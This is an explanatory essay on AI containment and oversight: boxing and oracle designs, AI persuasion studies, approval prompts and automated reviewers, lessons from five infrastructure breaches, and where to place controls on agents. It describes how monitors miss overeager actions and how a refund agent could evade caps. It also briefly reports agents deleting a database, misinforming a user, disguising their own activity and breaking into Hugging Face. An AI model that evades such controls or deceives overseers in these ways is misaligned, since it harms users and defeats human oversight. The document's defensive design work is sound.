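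The limit also has to cover the total across all answers. A team that asks 50 yes-or-no questions a day receives 1,000 bits in 20 working days, as many as that estimate gives for the long text. These bits are less dangerous because each one answers a question a person wrote, while in free text the AI also chooses the subject.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) calls this design a low-bandwidth oracle. In the most extreme version, people ask one question and the oracle can answer only yes or no. The paper considers it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. For more general answers, the operators estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit only messages shorter than K.

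Limiting the length of an AI's messages protects well against an argument for release, which takes some length to make, but much less well against a wrong answer to an important question. If a ministry asks whether a new pesticide is safe and will follow the answer, one bit is enough to cause a disaster, and 20 bits are enough to pick the worst compound on the list. K depends on what the reader is about to do as well as on the length of the message, so the operators can't set it by looking only at the box.

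Another fix is to change what the AI has an incentive to say. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may have an incentive to word an answer so that it causes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a city asks how many people will die in next year's floods. If the oracle predicts 200, the city may build barriers that make the prediction wrong, so a reward for accuracy favours an answer that doesn't prompt anyone to build them.

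*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a counterfactual oracle, which has no such incentive. In the original design, the system occasionally withholds an answer from everyone, and the designers use these occasions to make the oracle always predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It would then report the 200 deaths, and the city could act on the warning. The method works for forecasts that people can later compare with events. It doesn't help with designs or plans, which are valuable only if somebody uses them. It also assumes that training gave the oracle the intended goal.

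### Checkable answers and separate keys

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, the user can check them by multiplying, without having to trust the oracle. No other pair of factors above 1 would pass, so apart from the order of the two numbers, the answer leaves no room for a hidden message. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in a similar way.

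A proof leaves the oracle more freedom, though, because a theorem may have many valid proofs and the oracle's choice among them can carry information, as the last cent of the bill can in Lampson's example. The user can reduce this by having the checker report only whether the proof is valid, but then the user never learns how the proof works. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that even narrow mathematical systems pose risks, because a larger AI might exploit their flaws to manipulate the person using them.

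Outside mathematics, a check usually covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. A program may pass every test and still contain a back door. People have to take a new drug to find out whether it is safe, and by then it may already have harmed them. Checking works best when a problem fully defines what counts as a good answer, and many of the problems people want a very capable AI to solve do not.

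The operators can also make sure that the people who question the AI have no power to release it. Yudkowsky suggested similar variants of his game, including a committee that must agree to the release and a gatekeeper who can physically open the box but has no right to. If each of three guards had a 20 percent chance of giving in and they decided independently, all three would give in only 0.8 percent of the time. But guards who read the same argument don't decide independently, and if whatever persuades one of them persuades them all, the chance stays at 20 percent.

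A reviewer who reads only the transcripts, and whose existence the AI cannot discover, would be harder to persuade than a third person in the same chat. Separate keys also have to cover people who could release the AI without formal authority. Yudkowsky points out that with lax enough security, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. No arrangement of keys protects the waterworks, because the engineer can enter the dosing schedule without opening the box.

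### The undecidability result

Alfonseca and colleagues take a different approach and argue that containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of working out from any program and its input whether the program will eventually finish. Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this. The new proof turns a perfect harm detector into such a procedure:

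1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can always determine whether running a program R on an input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

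Amer and colleagues describe the same kind of limit for guards that read a program before it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers need to understand only the program they are building. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still surpass people at the tasks people face. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues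 that if a system always halts, whether it is aligned becomes decidable, though it may turn out not to be aligned.

CSER is right about what the theorem proves and doesn't claim that a complex AI would be predictable in practice. The theorem also defines containment strictly, requiring a control strategy to block the AI when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. A guard that blocks the AI in every uncertain case fails that definition but can still prevent harm, though it makes the AI less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible and would leave a small error rate.

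The result has little bearing on the boxing argument. A language model that must stop after 1,000 characters always halts, so its operators can run it in isolation and read what it wrote, but they still have to predict what another reader will do with the text. In the proof, harm is a single explicit instruction in the program, while at the waterworks it depends on the engineer and the pumps.

### How well AI persuades people

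Large experiments on political opinion now give much better evidence of AI's persuasive ability than the box games did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

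The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use moral appeals or storytelling, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The most persuasive settings also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told that GPT-4o version to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

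An AI with limited output may still be able to persuade people. A single 200-word message, only slightly longer than the 1,000-character answer in the table, was less persuasive than a conversation, but the published differences imply that it still moved opinions by about 7 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with human persuaders. Ordinary participants moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The AI models averaged almost 14 points in the two experiments that included the debaters.

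The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 90 seconds. This is the closest thing to an experimental test of a low-bandwidth box. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 without the limit. It lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as these experts, using only about 350 words in a typical conversation.

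Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for a boxed AI, which needs to change a guard's mind only once.

### Changing an opinion and persuading a guard

None of these experiments tested anyone whose job was to refuse. A participant who moves from 40 to 52 on a question about housing policy risks nothing and breaks no promise. A guard has instructions, colleagues to consult and a reason to expect manipulation, and might lose their job for giving in. An average shift of 12 points also doesn't show how many people would reverse a decision, since a guard firmly opposed to release could move that far and still refuse.

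But larger changes do happen. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

Getting people to act may also require different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at producing signatures.

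The effect on signing occurred mainly among people who already supported the cause. If guards behave similarly, the greater worry is a guard who already half believes the AI deserves more access, so operators should choose guards carefully. This is a guess from a very different situation, since signing a petition takes very little effort.

The experimenters also told the models to persuade, so the results show an ability, while the boxing argument also depends on a tendency to use it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The clearest case so far of such a tendency outside the laboratory is the AI Security Institute's test in which an agent pressed an open-source maintainer without specific instructions, and the maintainer refused.

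A second source of information may help a guard who has begun to waver. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that later corrections reversed the increase. But a correction can't undo the AI's release, so the guard needs it before letting the AI out.

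### Approval prompts

Ordinary users already guard something like a box whenever software asks them to approve an agent's next step. They can supply information that lower layers lack. For example, Andrew could have recognised that the gym reservation wasn't his if a prompt had shown whose it was.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of its permission prompts. Most requests may have deserved approval, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge how well the prompts prevent harm, we would need to know the share of harmful requests that users approve, which can't be calculated from the overall approval rate. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, all 10 could be among the 70 that users refused or among the 930 that they approved.

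Anthropic observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. Surapani and colleagues warn about the same effect. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. That may be a sensible way to supervise a long task, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

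A lower layer can save some of that attention. After Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it work inside the project folder without asking, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. A user who had faced 100 prompts a day would then face 16, mostly for steps the sandbox didn't cover.

The automated reviewer that can replace most of these prompts misses about 17 percent of overeager actions, those that go further than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are overeager. The reviewer would stop about 83 of those, miss about 17, and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A tired person might well do worse, but the 17 missed actions could include deleting a database. Anthropic therefore describes the reviewer as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

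The 17 percent figure also applies to an agent that is trying too hard to help. It could be very different for an attacker or a model trying to get past the reviewer. AI control is research on safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. Anthropic had a similar aim for Cowork's original virtual machine, which it designed to confine damage to the user's chosen folder if Claude ever behaved in a misaligned way.

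How well approval works also depends on what the approval prompt contains. A developer can probably judge a command that deletes temporary files, but Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on prompts. A plain description would be easier to read than the command, but if the agent writes it, the user is again acting on text that the AI chose. A safer prompt would take the recipient, the amount or the owner of a record directly from the system the action will change.

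## Infrastructure breaches that passed through valid operations

Attackers were doing damage through operations that systems normally accept long before companies gave AI agents access to those systems. Between about 2007 and 2025, five such attacks hit a uranium enrichment plant, three electricity companies, a central bank, the customers of a software company and a cryptocurrency exchange. In all five, the attackers first broke in, then caused harm through an ordinary kind of command, payment, update or approval that passed the checks applied to it.

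### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions a minute and break easily. An air gap protected its control systems, meaning they had no connection to the internet.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes Stuxnet at three layers. It spread through Windows computers, changed the programs in the industrial controllers that run the machinery, and damaged the centrifuge rotors. The plant's air gap blocked network connections from outside, but by Langner's account, contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on laptops and USB sticks that they connected to the plant's equipment as part of their job.

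An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), by the Institute for Science and International Security. It closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Langner found that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control room's screens and alarms.

A 2009 version changed the rotors' speed instead. It suspended the controller's usual program, so the speed stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, and any screen displaying it would have kept showing the normal value. Contrary to many accounts, this version did not replay any data.

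The later version of Stuxnet spread between Windows computers by exploiting previously unknown flaws and using stolen certificates to pass as legitimate software. In the controllers, Langner writes, Stuxnet used "legitimate product features". The devices that set the motors' speed carried out its commands as they would any others from the controller. Whether a speed was dangerous depended on the rotor's mechanics, which aren't part of a speed command.

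Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from international inspectors' reports that about 1,000 centrifuges broke in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to ten percent normally failed each year, or about 870 of the 8,692 then installed, so losing 1,000 in a few months was well above normal. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation that still left questions open. Their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), later attributed the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet without that caution. Langner still considered the outcome unclear in 2013.

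The attackers' restraint seems to have limited the harm. Langner argues that they wanted to wear the centrifuges out and make the failures look like poor engineering, since destroying many at once would have exposed the attack. The speed attack also did not interfere with a separate protection system that isolates failing centrifuges, and Iran had thousands of spares.

A Belarusian antivirus company reported Stuxnet in June 2010. By late September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Most of the published repairs fixed the layer that had delivered the software. In July the issuer revoked the certificates Stuxnet had used, and in August Microsoft began patching the Windows flaws. The maker of the controllers' programming software took two years to patch one weakness and, as of Langner's report, had not fixed the one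 that allowed false sensor readings. Iran's telecommunications provider cut Stuxnet off from the attackers' servers in August 2010, but the software could keep working without them.

### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The attacks came within 30 minutes of one another, and one company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, concludes that the attackers opened the circuit breakers through the companies' own control software. Malware helped them get in and slowed the recovery, but it didn't cause the outages.

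The attackers had broken into the office networks more than six months earlier, using emails with infected attachments. They stole passwords there and used them to enter the control networks through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users. The VPN appears to have required only a password, so the attackers could log in as employees. They then sent the substations the same command that a dispatcher would send before maintenance work.

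According to SANS and E-ISAC, application whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, might have blocked some of the early malware. It would not have stopped the attackers from opening the breakers, because they used remote-access tools that were already approved. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, still recommends whitelisting, along with stronger authentication and less remote access.

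Once the power was off, the attackers wiped computers and disabled the devices that relay commands to the substations. The companies restored the supply within hours by switching to manual operation, which limited the harm because it didn't depend on the damaged computers. They were still working under constraints two months later.

Neither report records which controls the companies later installed. SANS and E-ISAC suggested that the control software require confirmation before a breaker opens and limit the area each workstation can control. The area limit looks stronger, because an intruder who had taken over a dispatcher's screen could probably click the confirmation too. SANS and E-ISAC also warned that attackers might respond by sending commands straight to the equipment. In December 2016, malware did this at a substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour.

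### Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends payment instructions over SWIFT, a network banks use to exchange such messages. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's own computers to send 35 instructions totalling almost $1 billion. The US Department of Justice called these messages "real but fraudulent" in a 2018 criminal complaint. They were authenticated and came from the right bank, but nobody at the bank had authorised them.

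The break-in again came long before the theft. In January and February 2015 the thieves, posing as a job applicant, emailed bank employees a link to a résumé, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. In May somebody opened accounts in the Philippines under false names to receive the money.

The thieves also disabled the printer that recorded the bank's messages. Insurance Journal (2016) describes a police complaint by a bank official who came in on a Friday, part of the weekend in Bangladesh, and found the usual printed confirmations missing. He assumed it was an ordinary fault and asked colleagues to fix it, which took them more than 24 hours. According to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, the restarted printer then produced urgent messages from the New York Fed, which had become suspicious and was questioning the instructions.

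Five of the 35 payments went through, for a total of $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped $20 million and returned it, while the other $81 million reached the Philippines and mostly disappeared through casinos and a money-transfer business. The Fed held back the remaining 30 instructions, worth about $850 million. Some accounts attribute this to a misspelled name, and others to a sanctions filter that flagged the word "Jupiter", which was part of a Philippine bank branch's address and also the name of a sanctioned ship. If the second explanation is right, a check designed for another purpose prevented most of the loss by coincidence.

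Recovery has been slow. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports an order against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, where the accounts were held. Bangladesh Bank's own lawsuit, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026), was still open in April 2026, when the court ruled on which documents to seal.

SWIFT afterwards made security rules compulsory for the computers its customers connect to the network, which makes a break-in harder. It also began offering each bank a daily report of its payments through a separate channel. The report adds a check at the layer of business records, because an intruder who has altered the bank's own copies can't alter the report from the bank's systems.

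### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers broke into the system that assembles Orion from its source code and added a back door, a hidden way in, to the software. SolarWinds then signed the updates containing it and distributed them between March and June 2020.

A digital signature lets a customer's computer verify that a file came from the company and has not changed since the company signed it. This check protected customers against forged updates, but these updates passed it because the attackers had altered them before the company signed them.

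SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the back door. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used it against far fewer of them. US officials counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The harm was espionage inside those organisations' networks, and nobody has produced a reliable total for the losses. SolarWinds later agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

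The discovery came from outside the update process. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login. The employee told staff they knew nothing about it, and the investigation led to Orion. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy then took over an internet address that the back door depended on and used it to switch off many of the copies.

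SolarWinds redesigned its build process to assemble each release in several separate environments and compare the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all of them to avoid detection. This comparison happens before the release is signed. A signature check on the customer's computer can't detect changes made before signing, however strong the cryptography.

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost almost $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

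The ether was in a wallet that needed approval from several people, each with a key on a separate hardware device. The signers prepared their transactions on a website run by another company, Safe. Investigators working for Bybit found that the attackers had altered the site's code, and Safe traced the change to a developer's compromised computer. The page displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the request sent to the signers' devices replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves controlled.

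Every signature was therefore genuine, and the Ethereum network confirmed that enough authorised keys had signed. The hardware devices kept the keys secret but displayed the request in a technical form that a person could not easily interpret. Requiring several signers protects against one dishonest or careless person, but it did little here because all of them relied on the same altered page.

The theft was limited to that one wallet. Bybit borrowed ether to cover the gap and kept paying customers who wanted to withdraw. The network cannot reverse payments, and the thieves were converting the ether into other currencies within days.

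Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced its credentials before restoring the service. These changes protect the layer where the attackers got in. Security specialists also urged signers to decode each request with separate software and compare it with the transaction they intended. That check is closer to the point of harm, but it works only if signers do it every time.

### The five cases compared

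| Case and loss | What was guarded | What the guard could detect | Where the harm occurred | What limited it | What was added, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2007–2010; perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Network access to the control systems | No outside connection | Centrifuge rotors | Attackers' restraint, separate protection system, spares | Revoked certificates and patches, mainly in Windows |
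| Ukraine, December 2015; 225,000 customers without power for hours | Remote access to the control network | Valid password | Circuit breakers | Manual operation | Not reported; confirmation and area limits proposed for the control software |
| Bangladesh Bank, February 2016; $81 million | Origin of payment messages | Authenticated message | Account in New York | Payments held in New York, recipient bank in Sri Lanka | Rules for banks' computers; separate daily report of payments |
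| SolarWinds, 2020; espionage at nine agencies and about 100 companies | Origin and integrity of updates | Genuine signature | Customers' networks | A query about an employee's phone | Comparison of separate builds before signing |
| Bybit, February 2025; almost $1.5 billion | Keys and number of approvals | Enough genuine signatures | Ether wallet | The wallet's balance | Rebuilt website infrastructure; separate decoding of requests recommended |

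Four of the five guards checked where something came from. The VPN checked for an employee's password, SWIFT for the sending bank, the update software for SolarWinds' signature and the Ethereum network for the signers' keys. Each check gave the correct result. In the bank's case, the New York Fed became a confused deputy, meaning that the thieves tricked it into using its authority on their behalf.

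None of these cases is a pure layer mismatch like the gym booking, because the attackers first had to get past a boundary. The owner of that boundary varied. In Ukraine and at Bangladesh Bank, attackers broke into the victims' own office computers. Bybit and Orion's customers each depended on a supplier whose systems the attackers had entered, and Natanz depended on its contractors. Better passwords at Bybit would not have protected the website that Safe ran. The altered page and the infected update both reached customers through channels they permitted.

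The cases also show a weakness in checks at higher layers. At Natanz, Bangladesh Bank and Bybit, people close to the point of harm could have recognised it, but the attackers controlled what they saw. Engineers in a control room add little safety if their screens get readings from the infected controller. The useful interventions mostly used information or equipment outside the attackers' control, such as a switch operated by hand, a bank in another country or a call to the employee whose name was on an account. A check therefore has to be at the right layer and get its information by a route that the attacker can't alter.

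The repairs suggest that lower layers still matter. After the Bangladesh Bank theft, SWIFT tightened the security of its customers' computers and added a check on the payments themselves. In Ukraine, a second login factor might have kept the attackers out of the control network, though it would not have distinguished a harmful breaker command from a proper one.

### What famous breaches leave out

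These five cases are a poor sample for judging how well any layer of defence works. They became famous because the harm was large or unusual, and they all involve a valid operation because they were chosen for that.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to break into a group of companies, and ordinary network and computer defences stop 990 of them. In the other ten, the attackers get in and steal money through valid payments. An investigator who studies only the thefts will find that these defences failed in all ten cases, although they stopped 99 percent of the attempts. A company that cut these defences to fund better payment checks could end up much worse off.

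The official documents mention a few of the missing cases. According to the complaint about Bangladesh Bank, the same group tried to enter the cinema chain AMC Theatres, but the FBI found no evidence that it succeeded. The group did get into Mammoth Screen, a British television producer, but somebody detected the intrusion and dealt with it. CISA mentions three more organisations in Ukraine that attackers entered without affecting operations. The documents cover each of these outcomes in a sentence or two and don't explain which defence, if any, was responsible.

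The same group's WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread between computers through a Windows flaw and encrypted their files. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and installing it would have blocked that route. Someone who started with WannaCry instead of the Bangladesh Bank attack might draw a different lesson, that companies should put their money into patching.

The record also misses successful attacks that nobody noticed. Someone submitted a sample of the first Stuxnet version to a public antivirus service in 2007, but by Langner's account, identifying it as malware took six years and knowledge of the later version. If the attackers had stopped after the valve attack, the damage at Natanz might still be blamed on unreliable centrifuges. Attacks through valid operations may be especially easy to miss because they leave records of normal activity. Missing these attacks biases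 the record in the opposite direction from missing the successes of lower defences, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

Even the well-known cases have gaps in their evidence. The American team behind CISA's alert relied on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC had more material, including malware samples and some logs, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack. They say victims very rarely publish their internal logs.

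A fair test would need a record of attempts as well as losses, including the layer at which each attempt stopped. The five breaches don't provide that record. One well-documented case is enough to show that a guard can work as designed while serious harm passes through a valid operation, but these five can't show how often this happens or whether the next pound should be spent on the network or the payment system.

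### When the access is deliberate

The attackers in Ukraine needed more than six months to reach the dispatchers' controls, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank took about a year from the first emails to the payments. SANS and E-ISAC point out that a long campaign gives defenders many chances to notice it. An intruder has to steal a password, move between computers and learn how an unfamiliar system works, and any of these steps can alert the defenders.

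An agent that a company connects to its payment system starts with the kind of access those thieves had to obtain. It has a valid credential and probably a description of each function it can call. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, there was no earlier intrusion to detect. In the invented example above, the defences that stopped 990 of 1,000 outsiders would not stop the agent, because the company has already let it in. An outsider who wants to misuse the agent may also need much less preparation, as in EchoLeak, which took one email.

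The five cases are therefore an imperfect guide to AI agents, and in this respect they probably understate the problem. When an agent has legitimate access, lower layers can still limit which systems it reaches, but they are much less useful as an early warning. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were closer to the older pattern, because they exploited flaws and used other people's credentials.

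A company using an AI agent has some advantages that the victims of these intrusions lacked. It knows the agent is there and can give it a separate account with fewer powers than an employee has, whereas the attackers in Ukraine blended in with authorised users. It can record the agent's instructions and switch the agent off. It can also deny the agent access, in advance, to the logs, confirmations and screens that people use to check its work. Bangladesh Bank couldn't do this because it didn't know that anybody else was using its payment computers.

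An agent's motives may also differ from the thieves'. The thieves planned the payments and disabled the confirmations, while an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake will usually leave the confirmation intact. Ordinary bookkeeping might then find the error quickly. But that tendency can't serve as a safeguard. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and Replit's agent gave its user wrong information about whether he could recover his data.

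In either case, the company would have little time to respond. A printer problem delayed Bangladesh Bank's staff by more than a day, and an agent could send 35 payment instructions in less time than it takes to restart a printer. A report the next morning would be too late, so payment limits and independent shutdowns have to take effect before anyone reads it.

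## Placing the control where the harm can be seen

A daily limit on payments works faster than any reviewer, but only if every payment has to pass through the software that applies it. These steps are one way to find the right place for such a control:

1. Name the harmful change of state, such as money reaching someone the company doesn't owe.
2. Find the layers at which that change differs from legitimate use.
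3. Among those layers, choose the one where a check is hardest to bypass.
4. List the routes beneath and around the check.
5. Bring the check any information it lacks, by a route the agent can't alter.
6. Test whether the harmful change can still happen, as well as whether the check refuses bad requests.

A company that starts with a tool it already owns, such as a firewall, skips the first two steps and can easily end up with a layer mismatch.

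### A refund agent

Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends refund requests to a payment system. The average refund is $30, so an ordinary day's refunds come to $30,000, and 50 of the 1,000 are for more than $100. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The harmful change is money going to someone the shop doesn't owe. A wrong refund looks like a proper one in system calls and network connections. The amount and destination in the API request reveal some wrong refunds. The shop's records reveal more, because they show whether the order exists, how the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded it. But no record shows whether a customer who reports a broken lamp is telling the truth.

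The payment system is the hardest place to bypass, since it runs on computers the agent doesn't control and the refund can't happen without it. Here are four possible rules, each used alone:

| Rule | Largest loss in a day | Honest customers who must wait for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Network allowlist with only the payment system's domain | No limit | None |
| Cap of $100 per refund | $100,000 at 1,000 refunds | 50 |
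| Cap of $5,000 per day, enforced by the payment system | $5,000 | About 830 |
| Matching order not yet refunded, money returned to the original payment method | Value of all orders still open to refund | 30 |

The allowlist doesn't limit the loss because proper and improper refunds go to the same domain. The $100 cap limits the loss to $100,000 only at the usual volume of 1,000 refunds. If the agent sent 10,000 refunds, the shop could lose $1 million. The agent could also get around the cap by splitting a $900 refund into nine $100 refunds.

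The daily cap holds no matter how many requests the agent sends, as long as the payment system keeps the running total. If each copy of the agent kept its own total, ten copies could pay out $50,000 a day. But $5,000 covers only 166 refunds of average size, and the other customers would have to wait. A cap this low suits a shop whose refunds average less than $5.

The matching rule removes most of the gain from fraud. A thief who has never bought anything gets nothing, and a customer who lies can recover at most what they paid. A malfunctioning agent could still refund thousands of customers who had not asked. The rule also delays refunds for people who have closed the card they paid with or who received the item as a gift, which in this example is 30 people a day.

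The shop could combine the rules. Refunds that match an order could have a daily cap of $45,000, one and a half times an ordinary day's total. The 30 exceptions, worth about $900, could share the $5,000 allowance, with a person approving each one. Few other customers would have to wait. The largest possible loss would rise from $5,000 to $50,000, but $45,000 of that could go only to people who had paid the shop at least as much as they got back. This is a good trade if the shop is mainly worried about theft, but less so if its main worry is a malfunction.

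### Routes around the payment check

If the agent can edit orders, it can get past the check by changing the payment method on file or marking a refunded order as unrefunded, because the payment system will then find a match. The agent should therefore have read-only access to order records. It also shouldn't be able to find an administrator's key that can raise the caps.

An agent that can issue gift cards, discount codes or free replacements can also give away the same value without sending a refund request, so each of these needs its own limit or has to count towards a shared one.

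A promise can also cost money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the legal authority of customer-service chatbots, discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. A payment cap would not have changed that answer. A shop could reduce the risk by having the agent quote its refund terms from a fixed text, though the agent might still add something of its own.

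The check also needs information from other systems. The payment system may have a record of the amount charged to a card but not of which items the customer returned. The shop's order system should send the order number and the amount that can still be refunded directly to the payment system, because a deceived agent could supply false details. Anthropic's repair of Cowork followed the same principle by giving a proxy the session's own token to compare with each request.

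### Testing what remains possible

The gym's booking software refused two kinds of request made on another customer's behalf and accepted the third. A tester who counted only refusals might have thought it worked fairly well.

Zhou and Zhang argue that tests of access control should also check whether unauthorised effects are still possible. An ordinary run may never include the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose a fault, so they recommend test environments that deliberately introduce such problems.

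For the shop, a tester with dummy accounts could request a refund to a new card, send two requests for one order at the same time, and split a large refund into small ones. After each attempt, the tester should check the account balances, because money can move even when the system returns an error message.

Timeouts are especially awkward because the first refund may have gone through. The usual remedy is to give every attempt at one refund the same identifier, so that the payment system can detect repeats. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the request, and the new requests then have new identifiers. A check on the order's remaining balance still catches them if the payment system keeps the first amount reserved until the outcome is confirmed. Customers whose first refund failed have to wait for that confirmation.

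Testers can only try the cases they think of, so Zhou and Zhang also propose effect contracts, which list everything a tool can access, send or change. Software can then compare the list with the policy before the tool runs. This check misses any effect the contract leaves out, and it may block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce.

### Turning a decision into kernel restrictions

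The payment check doesn't protect the customer files on the shop's own computers. The kernel on those computers can help, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* recommends using it as a backstop behind checks that have information about the agent's task.

AgentKernel, the operating system for agents that Zou and colleagues propose, connects the two. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out the permissions for that one call by intersecting three sets:

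S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

S_dev is the most the agent's developer allows, S_ops is what the company running it allows, and S_ctx is what the present context allows. Suppose the developer of a refund agent allows it to read orders, contact the payment system and send email. If the shop has banned email and the current job only involves checking an order, the agent may only read orders. Adding another policy can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it.

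Fixed rules make most of these decisions, and a language model judges the ambiguous ones. A privileged program then turns the result into a list of permitted files, network addresses and lookups, and installs it in the kernel through eBPF before the tool starts. The list also applies to any process the tool launches, and the program pauses any process that goes outside it. Afterwards, another component compares the agent's plan with a record of what happened, which can reveal actions that the agent reported but never carried out.

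This would stop a refund tool that secretly tried to copy the customer database to another host. It would not stop a refund to the wrong person, because the permitted network address is the same for every refund. The high-level check has to verify the recipient before the kernel restrictions take effect, and the kernel can't correct a mistake in the decision it receives.

Zou and colleagues give a design and a security argument for AgentKernel, but they do not measure how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent, and they leave formal proofs for later work. They assume that the agent can reach models, tools and storage only through three controlled connections, so an overlooked password or a direct route to a database would undermine their argument. The design's security also depends partly on language models, and nobody has yet established how well they resist attack in this role.

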